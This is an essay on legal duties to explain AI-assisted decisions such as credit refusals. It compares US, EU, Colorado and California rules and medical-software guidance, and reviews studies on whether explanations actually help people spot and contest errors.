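# Regulating AI explanations when evidence about their effects is missing or does not generalise

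## Explanation duties and the evidence they depend on

Many laws require organisations to explain decisions they make about people with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). The oldest example comes from consumer credit, where lenders in the United States have for about fifty years had to give reasons when they refuse an application. European Union law now gives people a right to an explanation of other automated decisions with serious consequences. These duties rest on the assumption that people can use an explanation to understand, correct or challenge a decision. Researchers have tested that assumption in some settings, with mixed results, but in many of the settings the laws cover, nobody has tested it.

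*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom an automated system turns down. She is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. Suppose, going beyond the paper's example, that the bank's file also lists a debt-collection account belonging to someone else with the same name. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites a 2013 US Federal Trade Commission study which found that five percent of consumers had errors on their credit reports that could mean worse loan terms.

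In the United States, a 1976 Senate report, quoted in a court opinion on Justia, predicted that giving rejected credit applicants reasons would show them where their credit falls short. If the lender had acted on misinformation, the statement of reasons would also give the applicant "a chance to rectify the mistake". These benefits are separate. Advice on how to get a loan later, which researchers call recourse, assumes that the refusal was correct, whereas contesting the decision means getting that refusal reopened. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse and contestation often require different information.

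An explanation is information that a person receives about why an AI system produced a particular output or how the system generally works. An explanation mandate is a legal duty to provide it. The affected person is the one the decision concerns, such as a loan applicant. The decision-maker is the person who decides with the system's help, such as a loan officer, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank. A mandate can serve either the decision-maker or the affected person, but at different times. A loan officer can use an explanation to catch a bad recommendation before acting on it, while an applicant usually sees one only after the decision has gone against her.

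### Three explanations of one refusal

Computer scientists have developed several ways to explain a single output, three of which are common. All three could describe this refusal accurately, but the applicant would learn something different from each.

Feature attribution methods, of which SHAP is widely used, give every input a number for how far it pushed the result up or down. Suppose the bank scores applicants out of 100 and lends to those with 50 or more, the average applicant scores 60, and she scores 41. A SHAP explanation would divide the 19-point gap among the inputs: minus 14 for the collection account, minus 9 for the low balance, and plus 4 for her income. The collection account, which is the bank's mistake, is now at the top of the list, so she has a fair chance of seeing it. The numbers are less useful for planning, because they do not show how her score would change if she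 saved more. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found that, in consumer-finance models, standard attribution methods can highlight features that applicants cannot change, or that would not alter the outcome if changed.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a person who earns £30,000 would have got a loan if they had earned £45,000. Software typically searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. In the case Günther and colleagues describe, the bank suggests that the applicant raise her balance to $14,000.

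This advice is concrete, but it does not mention the collection account. It may be equally true that she would have got the loan with no collection account on file. One decision has many true counterfactuals, and which she receives depends on how the software measures a small change. Huang and Grote give a similar case, in which a mortgage applicant's bank holds a wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that ratio would expose the error, but the applicant may not receive it. They recommend simply asking applicants to confirm the record.

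Even as advice, the $14,000 figure is less reliable than it seems. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will reach it at 34, and she will probably assume that being two years older makes no difference and that $15,000 would do as well as $14,000. Günther and colleagues show that both assumptions can be false for a complex model, so a formally correct counterfactual can mislead the person who follows it.

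Example-based explanations present a similar case from the model's training data. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) includes one for car insurance, which tells a driver about an earlier customer with a similar age, mileage and speeding record who later had an accident. The loan version might describe a 34-year-old with $3,500 in the bank and one collection account who later missed payments. A careful reader might notice the collection account and wonder why the bank thinks that person resembles her. She might also object, as a participant in the paper's lab study did, that one person's poor performance does not mean another will perform badly.

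This does not make feature attribution the best choice in general. If the bank had recorded the wrong balance instead, the counterfactual would have exposed the mistake immediately. US rules do not settle the choice either. They call for up to four specific "principal reasons", and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) observes that a broad range of explanations can satisfy that requirement.

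### From explanation to corrected decision

For the applicant to get her refusal reversed, she first has to receive a faithful explanation, meaning one that accurately reflects what the model did. She then has to read and understand it, recognise that something is wrong, and complain or ask for a review. Finally, the bank has to correct the decision.

The table follows 1,000 people whom a lender has wrongly refused. The shares are invented, and each applies only to the people who got through the previous step.

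| Step | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful explanation reaches the person | 0.8 | 800 |
| The person reads and understands it | 0.5 | 400 |
| The person recognises the error | 0.4 | 160 |
| The person acts | 0.25 | 40 |
| The deployer corrects the decision | 0.5 | 20 |

Multiplying the proportions at each step gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.02, so 20 people in 1,000 get a correction. No single proportion looks disastrous, and most would look respectable as an experimental result.

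Suppose a better-written notice doubles comprehension, from 0.5 to 1. If nothing else changes, corrections also double, to 40, but 960 people still have a wrong decision even though everyone who received a faithful explanation understood it. Perfect faithfulness on its own would raise the original 20 corrections only to 25, because faithfulness was already high. If everyone who recognised an error acted on it, the figure would be 80. An explanation mandate mostly affects the top rows of the table, while the lower rows depend on things like how much effort it takes to complain and whether the bank is willing to look again.

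Some shares are harder to raise than others. Recognition requires the applicant to know a fact that contradicts the bank's file. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that she often cannot see errors in lending data, since she typically knows only the details she entered herself. As for acting, Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision, so an applicant may win a review and still lose the case.

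The calculation also assumed that comprehension could improve while everything else stayed the same. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that gives reason to doubt this. In the experiment, 8,860 UK adults were randomly assigned to one of four explanation formats and asked to accept or challenge credit decisions about invented applicants. The comparison group saw all the data available to the algorithm, while another group saw only the features the algorithm used and the importance of each. Unsurprisingly, more people in the second group could name the most important feature (about 85%, against 67%), since the comparison group had no information about importance. But when the algorithm had wrongly refused someone because it ignored relevant information such as a high income, only about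 40% of the second group challenged the decision, against 51% of the comparison group.

People can therefore understand a model better and catch fewer of its mistakes. Belton and colleagues hypothesise that seeing the algorithm's logic led participants to check whether the algorithm had followed that logic rather than whether the logic made sense. In the invented example, if the notice that doubles comprehension also halves recognition, from 0.4 to 0.2, the number of corrections returns to 20.

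### Pi's argument and two gaps in the evidence

In *Beyond XAI* (2023), Yulu Pi argues that the purpose of explanation rules is to let people act in response to an AI system. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Whether a rule achieves this depends on how different explanations change what people know, and studies disagree about that. In one experiment Pi cites, interactive explanations improved non-experts' comprehension. In another, interactive explanations made the AI's help seem more useful but barely improved performance, and may have reinforced people's biases. Pi concludes that designing effective rules becomes "exceedingly challenging" without findings that either apply broadly or are tailored to the setting in question.

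The argument is persuasive when a duty's goal depends on someone reading the explanation, but less so when the duty is meant to change how the organisation behaves. A bank that must write down its reasons may stop using ones it would be embarrassed to send, whether or not applicants read the letter. The 1976 Senate report mentioned discriminatory practices before discussing what applicants would learn. Pi's claim is also about difficulty, not impossibility, and regulators often have to decide before the studies exist.

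Pi's "either" covers two gaps that call for different research. One is that a result averaged over many situations may describe none of them, as a small example from the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment shows. Across all five credit decisions, people who saw the features-based explanation were about 3 percentage points less likely to judge correctly than the comparison group. That average combines a gain of 2 points where the input data were wrong, a loss of 6 where the algorithm leaned too heavily on one feature, a loss of 11 where it left out relevant information, and no significant change on the two decisions that were correct. A regulator worried mainly about bad data would have reason to prefer the features-based explanation, even though it did worse overall. More participants would have made the 3-point figure more precise but no more relevant to that regulator, who would be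 helped by research into which circumstances turn a gain into a loss.

The other gap is that some duties have not been studied at all. The duty to explain credit decisions is old, yet Belton and colleagues report that little is known about how different techniques help consumers contest incorrect decisions. Pooling results from other fields does not fill such a gap, so someone has to run the missing study or give reasons to think that a result from elsewhere would hold.

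### Tests of the method, tests on simplified tasks and tests in real use

Whether a setting counts as studied depends partly on the kind of test. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels that researchers still use.

Tests of the method alone involve no human readers. Researchers compute a formal property of the explanation, such as how closely it matches the model's behaviour or whether it remains stable when an input changes slightly. These tests are inexpensive and are relevant mainly to the first row of the table. Even there, the result may depend on the criterion used, because criteria for faithfulness can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses this problem. A good score on any of these tests is not evidence that a loan applicant would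 understand the explanation.

Tests on simplified tasks give real people an artificial exercise, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation or working out what change would alter that output. In the survey for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants looked at a chart explaining why an AI system had declined an invented applicant, then judged whether such charts held enough information to answer particular questions. Such studies measure comprehension and sometimes recognition, but they may not test faithfulness at all. Binns and colleagues asked 325 people online to rate the fairness of fictional decisions, and explicitly set aside how well their explanations conveyed a model's actual logic.

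Tests in real use give the explanation to the people it is meant for while they do the task it is meant to support. For a medical system that means doctors making diagnoses, and for a refusal notice it would mean following real applicants and counting how many wrong decisions the lender reversed. These studies are slow and expensive, but they come closest to testing what a mandate is supposed to achieve. The other levels of testing are still needed, because an unfaithful explanation can be easy to follow. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) similarly notes that user tests can measure whether an explanation is intelligible without directly measuring whether it is faithful.

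Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the connections between the levels as open problems, including the question of which features a simplified task must keep for its results to be informative about the real one. In the credit experiment, for example, more than 90% of participants in every group caught the wrong input data, a far higher rate than the 0.4 in the invented example. But they had the applicant's true details in front of them, had been warned that the algorithm could make errors, and earned money for correct answers. A real applicant may have none of these advantages. The experiment also didn't measure anything corresponding to the 0.25 in the table, because no participant had to write to a bank.

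## What current laws require and what they assume about readers

Laws differ in what triggers a duty to explain, who receives the explanation and how clear it must be. All of these duties depend on the reader using the explanation, but legislators have seldom specified how.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply when a lender refuses credit or takes another adverse step, such as cutting an existing credit limit. The lender must notify a refused applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application, and must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The statement must give the principal reasons, and the lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed a qualifying score. Disclosures must be "clear and conspicuous".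 The duty has applied since the late 1970s, whether a person or a model made the decision.

The regulation's official commentary is more detailed than most newer laws. It requires the lender's reasons to be faithful, meaning that they accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The lender must also disclose a real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to credit. The rule therefore requires accurate reasons but largely leaves it to applicants to understand them.

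"Principal" is also imprecise, because the commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons for scoring systems. A lender may compare the applicant with the average applicant, or with people who only just passed. In the earlier example, the applicant lost 14 points for the collection account and 9 for her low balance, compared with the average applicant. Suppose that people who only just pass often have a collection account too, so that compared with them she loses 4 points for the account and 8 for the balance. Her balance would then be the main reason. She would probably see both reasons, because notices commonly give up to four, but in a model with dozens of inputs the choice of comparison could keep the mistaken record off the notice.

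The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these requirements to AI in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it concluded that a lender may not use a model too complex for it to give specific and accurate reasons. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on the bureau's sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the notice would need to describe the purchases that counted. Circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw more easily than it can change a regulation. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. Withdrawing any one circular makes little difference to a lender's basic duty, however, because the regulation and its commentary require specific and accurate reasons.

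These requirements assume that an applicant can connect a named factor to a fact about her own life. The woman in the example can do this with "collection account" because she knows she has never had one. To do the same with "proportion of balances to credit limits", she would need to know several figures and how the lender combined them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it, so she at least knows where to dispute the error.

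### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 25 May 2018, covers far more than credit, but its rules on automated decisions have a narrower trigger. Article 22 concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 lets a person affected by such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Article 12 requires the answer to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language, and normally gives the organisation a month to provide it. People who don't ask receive only the general information in a privacy notice.

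People argued for years about whether "the logic involved" meant how the system works in general or why it treated a particular person as it did. Only the preamble to the regulation mentions an explanation of the particular decision. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

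That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation without using the term, so a lender could follow it by giving the $14,000 advice without telling the applicant about the collection account. Article 15 also lets her demand a copy of her personal data, where she could find the account, but she would have to compare that copy with the explanation herself.

In its ruling, the Court was unusually open about its factual assumption that people can't properly use their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. This is a convincing reading of the regulation's purpose, but it establishes only that understanding is necessary for a useful challenge. The experiment by Belton and colleagues suggests that understanding may not be sufficient.

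The Court also ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The earlier *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 had already broadened what counts as an automated decision. Producing a credit score can itself count if the lender draws strongly on the score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22, mainly to clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal was part of a wider package on digital law. The part that legislators adopted in July 2026 concerns the AI Act and left Article 22 unchanged.

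### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the stand-alone ones, including systems for assessing creditworthiness, choosing job candidates and deciding on public benefits. Three of the Act's articles involve explanations, each for a different reader.

Article 13 requires companies that develop these systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also provide instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and that describe, where applicable, any features of the system that help explain its output. The article does not require developers to use a particular explanation method, or to show that deployers who read the instructions interpret the output correctly.

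The reader in Article 14 is the decision-maker, or whoever oversees the system. The system's design must enable that person to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output too much. This last requirement assumes that someone who knows about the tendency can resist it, a psychological claim that experiments can test.

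Under Article 86, a deployer that bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system must, on request, give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover critical infrastructure systems.

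Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not depend on full automation. It would apply when a loan officer refuses an applicant after looking at a score. Because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, it will probably be used mainly for decisions like this, which combine a system's output with human judgment. The article assumes that knowing the system's role helps the person judge or challenge the outcome. It doesn't define "main elements", and a deployer could list the factors without saying whether any of them counted for or against the person.

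EU legislators adopted an amendment on 8 July 2026 that changed when the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The new dates apply to Articles 13 and 14 because they are in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems.

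It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in a later chapter, on enforcement and remedies, and AKOS lists no change to it. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the original general date. But the right covers only decisions involving high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in the chapter that legislators delayed. A deployer could plausibly argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that nobody postponed the article. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, neither deployers nor affected people can be sure whether the right already applies or has moved to 2027.

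### Colorado replaces one explanation clause with another

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027. *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, lists "detailed consumer disclosures" among the things the new act leaves out. The two clauses on adverse decisions show what changed.

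| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A high-risk AI system made an adverse decision or was a substantial factor in it | An automated system "materially influenced" an adverse decision |
| Reasons | The principal reason or reasons, including how and how much the system contributed | A plain-language description of the decision and the system's role |
| Data | The type and sources of the data, in the statement itself | The types, categories and sources of personal data, on request |
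| Start date | 1 February 2026, then postponed to 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The new clause in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not include the words "principal reason". It gives a deployer 30 days after the decision to describe the system's role, explain the person's rights to correct data and seek human review, and say how to get further information. The act covers education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It mentions the "principal factors" behind an output only as something a human reviewer must be able to see. Based on the text of the act alone, a rejected tenant could learn that software scored the application without ever learning why the score was low.

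The new arrangement also assumes that people will ask for more information. Everyone who receives an adverse decision is supposed to get the first disclosure, but only those who ask learn what data the system used and where it came from. If one in four people asks, the other three have little chance of spotting a mistaken record, however clearly the deployer describes it in the second disclosure.

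A lender that refuses credit and sends the federal notice doesn't have to send another if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements. Rejected loan applicants in Colorado will still get reasons, because federal law requires them. The missing words matter more to tenants, students and job applicants, who may not get an equivalent federal notice.

### The dispute over what a Colorado notice must contain

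The legislature left much of the detail to the attorney general, who had to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. It wanted the rules to allow for differences between sectors while ensuring that people receive "meaningful and understandable information". The first draft was published on 11 August in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). It would restore the missing element by requiring a notice to describe the principal reasons "with specificity". Much as in federal credit law, a reference to the deployer's internal policies would not be enough.

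The draft went beyond the federal rules in several ways. If a reason rested on an inference, such as a guess at someone's socioeconomic status from their job history and location, the notice would have to identify both the inference and the data behind it. The notice would also have to show any score that a reason rested on and any factor that led to automatic refusal. A deployer that could not accurately explain why its system influenced the outcome would be breaking the law, even if its notice was clear. Notices would also have to use plain language and take account of the "vulnerabilities or unique characteristics" of the person receiving them, which assumes that a deployer knows a fair amount about its readers or will find out.

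Two of the sample notices in the draft would both count as specific under it, but one would help someone find a mistake much more than the other. The first tells a homebuyer that she cannot have a grant because her income exceeds the programme's limit of $75,000. A reader who earns $70,000 knows at once that something is wrong. The second tells a student that he will receive half his tuition, $16,850 in the first year, because of his income, the financial information in his bank statements and his school grades. He can't tell which of the three counted against him, or what figure the school has for his income.

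Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made this objection in a comment filed on 24 October. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of the comment, gives the example of a job applicant who learns from a letter only that the employer considered "employment information". If the letter instead reported four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, the applicant could dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement. Reporting such details seems the strongest of the published suggestions on notice content, because it directly addresses the recognition step. A deployer could do this with little effort when the decision follows a fixed threshold. It is harder with a model that combines hundreds of inputs and has no single threshold for any of them.

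Businesses mostly wanted the notices to contain less. An interim draft of 6 October required deployers to name the sources of personal data, including data brokers and the brokers' own sources. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce called this infeasible for companies with complicated chains of suppliers and asked that they report only categories, such as "consumer reporting agencies". The Chamber argued that the act's reference to "types, categories, and sources" of data would make no sense if companies had to name every source.

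That reading is doubtful, because the act's categories are categories of data, and the word "sources" would add little if naming a category were enough. The practical objection is stronger, since a lender may not know where its data broker got a record. The Chamber's fallback, naming only the direct supplier, would still have given the woman in the loan example somewhere to complain.

The Chamber also opposed giving people their scores on request, because competitors or fraudsters could use them to work out how a model operates. A single score reveals very little about a model, though many scores with their inputs could reveal much more. The Chamber wanted at least a year between publication of the final rules and when the duties begin. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar requests from technology and banking groups, along with worries about conflicts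 with existing law.

SIFMA (2026), which represents the US securities industry, proposed letting firms decline human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card refusals, when reassessment was commercially unreasonable. In return, the notice would have to state clearly the criteria that led to the denial. Applicants' ability to act on the notice would then be far more important, because they might not get a human review.

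Consumer groups generally thought the draft too weak. In a joint comment, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use several provisions to evade responsibility.

The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter of 3 December. The rules are not yet final, and a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI. In Staney's account, a rejected candidate still gets a disclosure within 30 days explaining the tool's role, and an employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information. The rules also presume that a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked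 at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence, for example that the hiring manager independently reviewed other substantial information. This presumption may matter more than the wording of any notice, because no notice is required unless the score materially influenced the decision.

### California puts the notice first

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they require businesses to provide much of the information before the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. In California, a business must give notice when or before it collects the personal information it plans to process. The notice describes which categories of information affect the output, how the business uses the output, what part a human plays, and what happens to people who opt out. In Colorado, a deployer can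 meet its pre-decision duty by posting a prominent public notice that it uses such a system, with instructions for learning more.

Californians can also request an account of their own case, covering the system's purpose, how it processed their information, its output and how the business used that output. Colorado requires its detailed disclosure when the outcome is adverse. California's access right is closer to Article 15 of the GDPR, so someone who was accepted on poor terms, or who simply wants to know, can also ask.

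California's rules have a much narrower trigger. They apply only if a system substantially replaces human decision-making, and only to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data. A system falls outside them if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. If a hiring manager interviews each candidate and also looks at an AI score, California's rules don't apply as long as the manager meets those conditions. In Colorado, on Staney's account, the employer is covered because the manager saw the score, unless it can prove the review was real. California's approach entitles applicants to less information when a capable person reviews the output, so it depends on those reviewers actually catching errors.

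The advance notice assumes instead that the applicant can choose between a system she has not yet encountered and an alternative process she knows only from a description. She has not been refused yet, so she has no decision to check for errors. The notice might help someone who already distrusts automated decisions, but no applicant could learn from it that the bank has the wrong debt on file.

### Software that advises clinicians

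In US medical law, whether software is regulated can depend partly on whether it explains its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption.

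In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on how it interprets the conditions. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's logic or methods, the underlying data, and the results of clinical validation. Clinicians should also be able to see what patient information the software used and what important information was missing. The FDA treats urgent decisions differently because clinicians may not have time to review this information.

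This exemption gives developers a stronger incentive to explain than most of the laws above. A developer whose software meets all four conditions avoids device regulation, including any requirement for FDA review before sale. But the condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation concerns what the developer intends the software to let clinicians do. A clinician who could review that basis may still accept the recommendation without looking, or may look and find the reasoning plausible when it is wrong. The exemption relies on clinicians to provide the safeguard that device regulation otherwise would, so it matters a great deal whether they behave as the condition assumes.

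### The assumptions compared

| Law | Reader | Main content | Applies from | Assumption about the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | In force since the late 1970s | Can connect a named factor to their own record |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Affected person who asks | Procedure and principles actually applied | 25 May 2018 | Can use an intelligible account to contest the decision |
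| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployer and decision-maker | Instructions, limits and help with interpreting outputs | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Will interpret outputs correctly and resist over-reliance |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person who asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 if read literally, but uncertain in practice | Can judge the outcome from the system's role |
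| Colorado SB 26-189 | Person with an adverse outcome | Plain description of the decision and the system's role, with data sources on request | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Will ask for more, and will recognise wrong data |
| California rules | Person facing a decision, before and after it | How the system works, then how it handled their case | 1 January 2027 | Can choose between processes in advance |
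| US medical-software exemption | Clinician | Basis for each recommendation | 2016 act, with guidance revised in January 2026 | Will review the basis and not simply defer |

The laws cover what an explanation must contain in much more detail than whether readers can use it. Several call for information that is "meaningful" or "understandable", but none of the provisions described here requires a deployer to test its explanation on a reader and report the result. US credit law comes closest to a testable standard, because an examiner can compare the stated reasons with the model. This checks whether the reasons are faithful to the model, but it doesn't involve applicants.

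In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) found a similar vagueness in policy documents and standards from the EU, the US and the UK. They concluded that "coarse notions and requirements for explanations" often inform such policies. They suggested that this is because policymakers see explanation mainly as a tool for managing risk, and because there is no consensus on what counts as a valid explanation or on how feasible it is to provide one to different people. The review predates the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and both Colorado acts. Since then, the Court has ruled out bare formulas and Colorado's drafters have written sample letters, so the criticism now applies less to the content of explanations, but it still applies to their use. The Colorado draft would have accepted the letter about the $75,000 limit and the letter about the scholarship as equally specific,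 although only the first gives its reader a figure to check.

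## From legal text to the explanation people receive

Software developers do much of the work of complying with an explanation mandate, but they rarely have training in writing for patients or loan applicants. If they can't turn a rule into an explanation those readers can use, the later steps towards a corrected decision hardly matter. In 2025, researchers from three US universities reported two experiments, with 194 participants in total, that tested whether developers could do this and whether the rule's wording or enforcement made a difference.

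### Developers write for nurses and patients

The first experiment used a homework assignment for 124 graduate students, most of whom had already worked as software engineers or data scientists. The students had to explain a smartphone app that screens people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A nurse or volunteer would photograph a patient's retina, and a model would grade the disease from 0 to 4. Each student spent about eight hours building web pages that explained the system in general and two individual results. They had attended two lectures and a lab session on explanation methods, but nobody had taught them about the disease or communicating with patients.

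The researchers randomly assigned each student one of six versions of a written policy to follow. The short policy was a single sentence from the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The long one added a list of requirements, including non-technical language at an eighth-grade reading level, a description of the system's limitations, and evidence that the documentation served its purpose. Each policy gave one of two purposes (helping people work effectively with AI, or preserving their dignity) or no purpose.

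The researchers then coded each submission on 49 points, including whether it met nine of the policy's requirements. They made these judgements themselves, after talking to manufacturers, regulators and medical practitioners, and did not measure what nurses or patients understood.

Students did well on the technical requirements. About 82% reported the model's accuracy, 68% explained individual results in a way a machine-learning expert could follow, and 61% described the system and the model's role in it. But only 2% gave explanations that the researchers considered clear and accessible to the people who would use them. The reading-level requirement made no detectable difference to this. The long policy, unlike the short one, asked for limitations and ways to report problems. It led more students to include them, but most still left them out. The stated purpose had almost no effect.

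Students seem to have given the kinds of explanation they already knew how to produce. Although 81% said they were writing for medical professionals and 48% for patients, 98% included an image that highlighted parts of the retina. They usually made the image with a standard software tool and often gave no advice on how to read it. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Others reported that the model was less accurate for some groups of patients but did not tell the nurse to take extra care with those patients.

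The second experiment, with the other 70 participants, tested stronger enforcement. It increased formal compliance, but most explanations were still poorly suited to medical professionals and patients. Participants made technical errors, wrote for other developers and used medical jargon about as often as before. The only clear improvement was in how well the explanations fitted the setting in which people would use the app. About two-thirds of participants failed at this, for example by not telling patients what to do next. The researchers suggest that even a participant who was merely ticking boxes had to think about harms and how to report them.

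*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) had warned that rules which ignore technical realities could reduce AI governance to a "box-ticking" exercise. In this experiment, including the required items did some good. A patient who learns that she needs to see an eye specialist benefits even if she understands nothing else on the page. But an inspector who checked only whether each required item was present would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations had improved for patients.

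### Would professionals have done better?

The 2% figure is not a reliable estimate for industry. The students worked alone, whereas a company that makes medical devices may have designers, compliance staff and clinical advisers. They were graded on discussing compliance rather than achieving it, so they had less at stake than a company facing a fine. But their course had probably taught them more about responsible AI than most working developers know.

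The comparison between policies is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random. However, some students compared their policies, which would have made any difference between the groups harder to see, and the experiment was too small to detect effects that were less than moderate. Wording might also matter more in an organisation that employs someone who can act on it. Many of the students did not know how to write at an eighth-grade reading level, an instruction that a technical writer could use.

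Professional developers have similar trouble with privacy law. In *Sorry for bugging you so much*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave 30 of them three programming tasks on a health app, each requiring a GDPR-compliant solution. Of the 90 solutions, 79 did not comply. Developers attempted compliance in 3 of 30 solutions when their instructions did not mention privacy, 6 of 30 when they received a reminder, and 8 of 30 when they could also message a privacy expert. Only 4 of the 10 developers with access to the expert asked whether their work complied, and developers often worried about being a nuisance. The tasks involved handling data, not writing explanations, but the results suggest that experience and access to expertise do not solve the problem by themselves.

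For *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), volunteers used their GDPR rights to ask 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden how they set premiums. These replies also had shortcomings and omissions, although they came from large companies with legal departments. The study found that differences between the language versions of the GDPR could lead to different interpretations. Given these studies, the students' inexperience is unlikely to explain the whole result, though professionals with time, support and access to patients would probably have scored well above 2%.

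### Drafting the rule with a developer in the room

A rule might be better worded if someone who has to comply with it helps write it. Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, tried this over ten weeks with two undergraduates, one in sociology and one in computer science, each advised by a professor and a doctoral student. After a week of background reading, they spent seven weeks drafting and revising. Each week the sociology student wrote a rule, and the computer science student tried to comply with it for a medical or lending model and produce evidence that she had. She often also tried to write an obviously bad explanation that still met the rule, to help the team find loopholes.

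The first drafts were vague. One required developers to show the "confidence" of each output, and the engineering side could not tell whether this meant the model's certainty about a case, the reliability of the explanation or the model's overall accuracy. The policy student replaced it with a reference to industry best practices, but the field had no agreed practice, and the team eventually dropped the requirement.

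Precise rules also caused problems. To keep explanations from being long and discouraging, one draft limited them to three lines of 12-point type. The engineering side could not fit what it considered adequate information into that space. After the team removed the limit, the explanations became longer and easier to understand.

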